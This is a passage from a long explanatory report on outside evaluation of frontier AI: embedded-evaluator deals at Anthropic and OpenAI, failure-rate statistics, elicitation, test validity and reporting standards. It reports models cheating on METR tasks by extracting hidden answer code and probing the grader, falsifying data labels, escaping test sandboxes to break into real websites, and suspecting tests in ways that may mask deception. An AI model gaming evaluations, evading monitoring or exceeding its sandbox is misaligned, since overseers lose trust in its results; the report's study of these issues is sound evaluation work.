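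In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal AI tools. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company supplied their equipment and workspace. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

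OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a shorter review of the company's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and for Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings.

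| Agreement | People and time | What they may examine | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no end date in Anthropic's pledge | Models, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic, which takes its own risk teams' access as the standard |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would give it away | OpenAI, which also approves the employees whom Apollo may speak to freely |
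| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, then its monitoring | METR sets the priorities for the first, within one training run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Selected alignment tests, a handful of models with their reasoning text, past transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI, which rules on each further request and approves the staff |
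| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers, for a continuing collaboration | Model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training | OpenAI, according to what the work needs |

The most important difference is that METR's team at Anthropic begins with about as much access as the company's own risk assessors, while the teams at OpenAI begin with an agreed list and have to ask for anything else. This makes it harder for the teams at OpenAI to investigate unexpected findings. Transluce will at least report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

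A narrow scope still leaves room for serious work. Six people working full-time for four months would give Apollo about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks in METR's first pilot at Anthropic. METR can choose its own searches and experiments within the training run it examines at OpenAI. Goodfire's role seems closer to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the role looks a lot like contract work.

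### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Von Arx objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and was glad the programme existed, but concluded that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge and presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz found plausible.

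In its reply to NPR, OpenAI said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the list, and could use a set process to obtain official statements about what they had learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

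The critics are right about the pledge. Transluce, which agreed to the terms and has little reason to belittle its own project, writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, but Anthropic had agreed to broader access a month earlier without them. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. That assessment will be a better test of whether OpenAI has gone back on its promise or is only slow to fulfil it.

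The request for access to Slack is the hardest of these to judge. Messages between colleagues may be the best record of what they really think of a safety test, but they also contain unrelated personnel matters and business plans. OpenAI could open only the channels used by its safety and training teams, or let assessors search for messages about an incident under investigation.

Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. Before Anthropic published the terms, SE Gyges argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The same objection applies to OpenAI's arrangement, since no law requires any of these five arrangements. Wide access also doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the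 evaluators found most informative. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported.

### What developers risk

Developers have good reason to worry about security. OpenAI described an outside cybersecurity evaluation in which a misconfigured test environment was connected to the internet. The model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the fictional target's. But developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which models reached the internet during its own cybersecurity tests and got into other organisations' systems. These incidents are a better reason to check every test environment, whoever runs it, than to keep outsiders away.

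Deeper access also gives evaluators, or anyone who hacks them, more to steal. For example, an expert may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from its word probabilities. Charnock and colleagues recommend interfaces that let evaluators run certain analyses without handing over the model. Other tools can keep both the model and the tests secret, but they do not yet work efficiently for very large computations.

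Sensitive work may be safer in the developer's offices than over the internet, where an attacker may need only a stolen password to get in. Other fields have ways to protect secrets during such visits. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms and can read a bank's systems but not change them. In American patent lawsuits, experts read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers and may not take copies away. An AI developer can similarly lend evaluators laptops, log what they open and check the notes they take out.

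These measures do less to protect information that evaluators remember. Someone who spends months inside a company will overhear plans and learn how its engineers solve problems, and may later work for a competitor. Contracts can require a waiting period before such a move. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that an evaluator with such a contract could be less of a risk than an employee who is free to join a rival at once. But a long waiting period would deter some of the few people who can do this work.

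Legal exposure is harder to deal with, because a court could presumably demand an AI evaluator's findings, just as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. An evaluator can agree to warn the developer of such a demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but cannot promise that it will stay secret. While these assessments are voluntary, a developer that allows one takes on a risk that a competitor can avoid by refusing, which is an argument for requiring assessments of all large developers. The risk is a poor argument for secrecy, since the purpose of an assessment is to find problems that the company might prefer to keep quiet.

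Staff time is the easiest concern to address, at least for a large developer. Engineers, lawyers and security staff have to set up accounts, vet the visitors and answer their questions, but they already do much of this for every new employee. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the work further. The burden is heavier for evaluators, who may have to give up other work to spend months at one company. A small hiring-software vendor could not host a permanent team, but it could set aside two days for questions and let the evaluator read the training records in a meeting room.

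### Evaluators without an invitation

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups who evaluate a tool uninvited may break its terms of use, which can forbid automated requests, invented accounts or attempts to provoke harmful answers. An advocacy group that sent 200 made-up applications through the hiring tool could lose its account or receive a letter from the vendor's lawyers.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create "targeted safe harbors" for such work. These rules would protect evaluators from penalties for safety research and auditing done in good faith, provided that they follow established best practice. A developer could introduce one quickly by promising in its terms of use not to sue or ban researchers who qualify. A law would take longer, but the developer could not withdraw it after an embarrassing report.

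A rule that covers only accredited organisations will do little for a reporter or a doctoral student, but if it covers anyone who claims to be a researcher, a criminal looking for weaknesses could make the same claim. It would make more sense to judge people by what they do than by who employs them, for instance by whether they collected only the personal data they needed and told the developer about a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

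Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which someone suffers harm and can hold nobody responsible. A safe harbour could reasonably stop a developer from suing testers for breaking its terms of use. But if a model breaks into a website, as one did during the misconfigured test, the website's owner should still be able to claim compensation for any damage.

Legal protection would not give uninvited evaluators any more access. The advocacy group could publish its 200 results with less fear of a lawsuit, but if the tool scored carers lower, the group would still need the vendor's cooperation to find out why.

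## Choosing methods and judging what the results show

The firm that the employer picked can investigate the hiring tool by submitting made-up applications, asking people to try to trick the tool, watching recruiters work with and without its scores, analysing last year's decisions, or reading the vendor's records and talking to the vendor's staff. Each method suits different questions. If the employer wants to know whether the scores change whom recruiters invite, made-up applications will not help, however many the firm submits, because no recruiter decides on them.

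### Five methods and the claims they support

| Method | Procedure | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Give the tool a fixed set of tasks and let software or another model score the answers | The tool succeeds at tasks like these at a certain rate, under the stated settings | People who use the tool will do better or worse |
| Adversarial testing by people | Give skilled testers a goal and a budget, and let them adapt their attacks as they go | A particular failure is possible, if someone can reproduce it | No successful attack exists |
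| Controlled study with users | Assign people at random to work with or without the tool, and compare the results | The tool changed how these people did on this task | Other people, or a newer version, would show the same effect |
| Field test | Use the tool for real on a limited scale, or analyse records of its use | Certain things happened in this setting during this period | The tool caused them, unless there is a comparison group |
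| Review of documents and interviews | Break an organisation's argument into claims, and check each against records and staff accounts | The evidence is, or is not, good enough for the conclusion | The tool behaves as the documents describe |

Evaluators can cheaply repeat an automated test on every new version of a model, but UK AISI finds that question-and-answer tests of scientific ability can be difficult to interpret. A model may answer virology questions well and still be a poor guide for a novice in a laboratory. A controlled study measures directly how much the model helps novices, for instance by giving some of them the model and others only a search engine. UK AISI has run several such studies, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer may release a newer model before one ends. It therefore makes sense to run the question-and-answer tests on every version and save controlled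 studies for models that score worryingly well.

In adversarial testing, a success is much easier to interpret than a failure. One attack that others can reproduce proves that the fault exists. If the testers find nothing, the tool may be safe or the testers may not have been good enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to weigh a search that finds nothing. Suppose a campaign finds a serious fault in 90 per cent of unsafe models and appears to find one in 10 per cent of safe models. If a model seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe beforehand, a campaign that finds nothing lowers the chance that it is unsafe to 10 per cent. But if the campaign instead appears to find faults in 85 per cent of safe models, perhaps because its scorers count harmless answers as harmful, the chance falls only to 40 per cent.

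These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. To estimate the first rate, testers have to try their method on a model they know has the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers find the fault. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much weight to give a report that experts found nothing.

Field evidence covers situations that nobody thought to test, but only if somebody recorded them. The employer's records show which applicants the tool rejected, but not how well they would have done the job. If fewer women reach interview after the employer installs the tool, the cause could be the tool or a change in who applied. The employer could separate the two effects by introducing the tool at a random half of its sites first and comparing them with the rest.

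### Elicitation

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do in a test. UK AISI lists several techniques, including prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up a task, tools such as a command line, and software that guides the model through many steps. Evaluators can also generate several answers and pick the best. These techniques can change the score a great deal without changing the model itself. For example, a model that fails to write a working program in one go because of a single typing error may succeed if it can run the program, read the error message and try again.

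Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. If it has a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten. The 65 per cent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can immediately see whether a password works, while the 10 per cent figure is more relevant to a recruiter who reads only the first answer. OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider reporting the expected cost of a success. At $5 an attempt, each solved task would cost about $50 on average, which most serious attackers could afford.

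Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they try 50 prompts on the same questions and report the best score, part of that score is luck. NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five questions, adjust prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent of the full set, and calculate the final score on the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which they have not looked at before.

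This makes the final score less precise. With 200 questions, only about 50 may be left for the final score, and a result of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep a larger share for the final score.

Not every claim requires evaluators to seek a tool's best possible performance. The hiring firm should use the employer's own instructions and settings, since otherwise it would be evaluating a better tool than the employer has. For comparisons between models, NAAIMES calls for identical scoring but allows different prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly with another.

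Scores can also drop because of how a provider runs a model. Some providers use a compressed version to save money, and some limit how much text the model can take in. Evaluators can catch this by first running a few questions and comparing the results with published scores.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the hiring firm submits 300 applications and finds no serious error. If the tool fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the failure rate at which n clean trials would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 clean trials, the firm can rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent.

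The same formula gives the number of trials an evaluator needs for a good chance of seeing at least one failure. The table uses figures from Kaur. Its middle column is for 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials show no failure | Trials needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
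| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Whether an upper bound of 1 per cent is good enough depends on the harm and on how much people use the tool. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 20 failures a year for an employer with 2,000 applicants a year, and 10,000 failures a day for a chatbot that answers a million questions a day.

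The probability that the tool is safe also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test, so the bound doesn't mean that the tool has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 2,000. After 520 trials without a failure, the chance of the worse rate is still about 44 per cent. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower that chance to about 7 per cent. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can give useful evidence about common failures, and objects to critics who dismiss them altogether. However, if the worse rate is below about one in 70,000 and the alternative is half that, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds of the worse rate, so a developer worried about failures this rare needs another kind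 of evidence.

One alternative is to split a rare failure into stages, an approach that *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s. Suppose an attacker has to get past a filter and then persuade the model to reveal a password. If testers fail in all 300 attempts on the filter, and in another 300 on the model with the filter switched off, each stage has an upper bound of about 1 per cent. Multiplying these gives a bound of about one in 10,000 for the whole attack, which would take about 30,000 trials to establish by testing the whole attack directly. Confidence falls from 95 to about 90 per cent, because both bounds have to hold. The testers also have to assume that attacks which pass the filter are no better than others at persuading the model, and this assumption may be wrong.

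### Related and unrealistic test cases

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but evaluators often produce test cases by varying a few templates. If the hiring firm wrote 12 applications and made 25 versions of each, a tool that handles one version correctly will probably handle most of the others from that template correctly too. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The firm's 300 trials are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent. The firm would need roughly 10,000 trials instead of 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure. These figures are approximations, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence statistically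 for the final report.

Published benchmarks can contain much less information than their number of questions suggests. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Models tended to get all the questions about a rule right or all of them wrong, so the benchmark contains about as much information as 130 independent questions. Once the researchers allowed for this, they found no significant difference within any of the four closest pairs of top models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent.

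Asking the same question repeatedly shows how much the answers vary. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) collected 100 answers to each prompt at each setting. With only a few answers, the estimated failure rates were close to zero, and the estimates stabilized only after a moderate number. Even a hundred answers to one question are weak evidence of how a tool will answer other questions.

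An evaluator therefore has to decide what counts as a trial. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful answer to four of 328 prompts, after collecting five answers to each. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users, from the published figures. In adversarial testing, an expert who sends a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply has completed one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported failure rate of 0 per cent does not show that there were no failures if the report gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding rule.

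Unrealistic test cases are harder to correct for because no formula can do it. A run without failures puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate only for cases like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Since the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, the test sets might still resemble what attackers write. The hiring firm can check more easily by comparing its made-up applications with real ones, which probably contain more spelling mistakes, odd job titles and unexplained gaps.

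The evaluator must also be able to recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If an automatic scorer misses half of all failures, 300 test runs with no recorded failures rule out only failure rates above about 2 per cent.

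### How to show that a test measures what it claims

A test has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence of validity. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately.

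A sensible-looking test can measure something narrower than intended. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on that exam does not predict how it would handle larger numbers. A test that requires a strict answer format may partly measure whether the model can follow that format.

Take the paired applications that test for bias against carers. The hiring firm could check this test in several ways:

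- Ask carers and recruiters whether the pairs cover the forms such gaps usually take.
- Submit pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of hobbies. If their scores differ just as much, the test is mostly picking up noise.
- Ask the vendor for a copy of the tool that deliberately deducts points for gaps, and see how often the test detects it.
- Compare the results with real records, and later with what happens to next year's applicants.

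The deliberately biased copy is the most useful of these if the test finds nothing, because without it the firm cannot tell whether the tool is fair or the test is too weak to detect bias. The comparison with later outcomes is the most convincing but the slowest.

Test developers sometimes find that their own methods fail such a check. Apollo Research had tests for the precursors of scheming, the simpler abilities that a model would presumably need to work covertly against its developer. According to Apollo's publication list, *A Science of Scheming*, these tests had "limited predictive power" for results on its tests of scheming itself. An evaluator who used only the precursor tests could have been wrongly reassured or alarmed.

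### The current checklist

The best-practice document that NAAIMES published in July 2026 is the most up-to-date official guidance for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. Apart from defining the objective and what to measure, and keeping the three sets of questions separate, its main steps are:

- If an ability has several parts, measure them separately.
- Read some of the questions. Check that they are neither too easy nor too hard for current models, and whether the models may have seen the answers in training.
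- Run each question several times, and calculate how many questions the comparison needs.
- Check automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.
- Begin with small runs to find bugs.
- Keep the full logs, with the model version, provider, settings and code.
- Read transcripts, especially of failed or strange runs, and look for cheating, misunderstood instructions, refusals and signs that the model suspects a test.
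- State the uncertainty of every result.

A small firm could follow most of these steps with one competent programmer and a statistician. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in its summary that the guidance does not cover adversarial testing, tests of AI agents, controlled studies with users, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. The evaluations that had the most trouble in 2026 were largely in these areas.

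### A conclusion that rested on 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

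METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the staff survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 per cent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49 per cent. Staff read at the start that the survey would help to rule a danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

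Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then chose the lowest answer and one never answered directly, yet Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR rated Anthropic's reasoning, the clarity of its evidence and the truth of its claims separately, so it could state both its agreement and its criticism clearly. A single overall grade would have hidden one or the other.

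METR recommended some easy fixes for the survey: neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1 per cent. Better questions may not be enough, though, because METR's earlier experiments made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. Interviews would probably be more useful for collecting specific examples of what the model had failed to do. The underlying problem also persisted in Anthropic's next report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that report, noted that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had reached their ceiling as well.

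### A model that cheated

METR measures the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. An agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal how METR would test the final one.

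| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success measures how well the model finds flaws in METR's software. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. More runs of the same tasks would not have solved this, because each estimate uses a different definition of success.

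Cheating had been a growing problem. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating. Models can also exceed the test's range without cheating. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

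METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This basis is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement, because a trend is least helpful when a model departs from it. METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI reported it, so OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

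### A model that suspected a test

Apollo Research faced this uncertainty in October 2026, when it assessed Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon for covert actions and deception. The model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but it also mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, which Apollo said reduced its confidence in the improvement. When asked whether it was being evaluated, Argon greeted "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" and reasoned about being honest in both its reasoning and its answer. It also scored near the maximum on Apollo's tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, which made Apollo less sure of the upper limit of that ability.

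A month earlier, Apollo had seen an even larger contrast in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41 to 51 per cent of Astra's samples included statements that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for the work, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. A larger sample would have made the 0.17 per cent figure more precise, but the figure would still have come from a model that often showed signs of suspecting a test.

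A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that it is pretending. When Apollo told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, the model still answered correctly. It showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52 per cent of the samples with this threat and in none of the samples without it. A well-behaved model might notice that a scenario is contrived and act no differently, but a deceptive model could produce the same results.

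An evaluator could compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it does not. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning. Finding no difference would be only limited reassurance, because NAAIMES cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios and records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use would help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators looking for deception increasingly need to examine the inside of the model as well. METR thinks that testing GPT-5.6 Sol's successors before release cannot show whether they have merely become better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

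## Reporting: what is published, removed and disputed

Suppose the firm evaluating the hiring tool has finished and found that 40 of 200 men and 24 of 200 women reached interview, an impact ratio of 0.6. The employer must decide whether to renew the licence. Applicants want to know whether the tool treated them fairly, and the vendor doesn't want competitors to learn how its product works. The report has to be useful to all of them, and the vendor will probably dispute part of it.

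### What a usable report contains

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, sets out a minimum for any evaluation report: its purpose, the method, the version and settings, the limits of the results, and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Readers also need to know what access the evaluator had and whether anybody removed information before publication. With invented details, the first page of the firm's report might look like this:

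| Item | Entry for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Claim | Women reached interview at 0.6 times the men's rate |
| Scope | All 400 applicants for office and warehouse jobs in the past year |
| Version | 4.2, with the employer's own instructions and cut-off score |
| Access | The employer's records and a five-day login; no training data |
| Method | Impact ratio from the records, plus 300 made-up applications |
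| Uncertainty | 95 per cent interval for the ratio: 0.38 to 0.96 |
| Untested conditions | Disability, job offers, and version 4.3 |
| Conflicts of interest | Fixed fee from the employer; no other business with the vendor |
| Redactions | The vendor removed a description of how the tool weighs work experience; the findings do not depend on it |

The measured ratio of 0.6 is below the employer's threshold of 0.8, but the interval in the uncertainty entry shows that the true ratio may be somewhat above 0.8. The interval excludes 1.0, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the women's lower rate. In a similar example from ISED, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better.

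Two published templates cover most of these items in more detail. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew on 25 earlier works to propose a record of the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card describes:

- who the evaluators are, with their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and which changes would make the findings out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
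- who chose them and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for a correction

Throughout the card, evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The whole thing can be a section of an existing report.

STREAM, the other template, is a checklist of 28 criteria for describing the test itself. Its first version covers only question-and-answer tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities, so it leaves out adversarial testing and studies with users. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) sets out the criteria in six groups: the danger the test relates to, the questions and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, a comparison with people or another reference point, and the interpretation. The last group includes what result would have proved the conclusion wrong,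 how much time the company had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

Reed and colleagues show how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. In the version the test's makers recommend, the model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 35 per cent. OpenAI disclosed the answer format, and the makers published their recommendation only after OpenAI's report appeared. But a reader who didn't know that the format made the test easier could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

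A small firm evaluating a hiring tool would not need all 28 of STREAM's criteria. It could use the audit card almost unchanged. The most useful addition from STREAM is probably the comparison with people, which here means the recruiters' own record before they had the tool.

### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, against the audit card. They gave each item a 0 if the report did not cover it, a 1 if the information was minimal, and a 2 if it was comprehensive.

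| Item | Average score |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Justification of choices | 1.10 |
| Review and corrections | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of evaluators | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.86 |

Readers could therefore usually learn what a test was about, but seldom how much the evaluators could see or who had paid them. Outside evaluators were no better than developers at disclosing payment, and all seven of their reports in the sample, including those by METR and the British institute, scored zero on that item. The scores measure only how thorough the reporting was, so a report that explained why nobody had reviewed the work could get full marks for review.

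Reed and colleagues picked three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed available, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 STREAM criteria in their tally, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question from a test, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions under which its conclusion would have been wrong. Even counting criteria met only in part, the Gemini report met at most five of 19 applicable criteria for any individual test, and the Claude report at most 11 of 23.

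For most criteria, at least one developer already follows the best practice, so developers could improve considerably by copying each other. Gemini's report included confidence intervals for the virology test but no scores for human experts, while the other two reports included expert scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Gemini's results, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests. All three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't be expected to follow it exactly.

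*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a more recent and much larger study, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7 per cent of the fields checked. Some of these gaps may lie in the databases that supplied the results rather than in the original reports.

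They also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported on the same pair, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. A reader who sees a published score therefore usually cannot compare it with anyone else's, and has reason to think a second team might have got a noticeably different number.

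### Three METR reports

Evaluators can complete a template in full and still have to leave out their best evidence. In 2026 METR published three reports under different terms, and the outcomes differed from what a reader would expect from the terms alone.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, is a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked it which non-public information could appear, and then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. Each company could redact or anonymise its own information, and could leave silently at any point before it had approved the use of that information. All four named companies stayed,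 but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October, under terms that gave Anthropic more power. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic offered METR employee-like access, and they read only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto it. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

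In November METR published its assessment of how fast AI research at Anthropic was speeding up, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that redactions had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

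| | May | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
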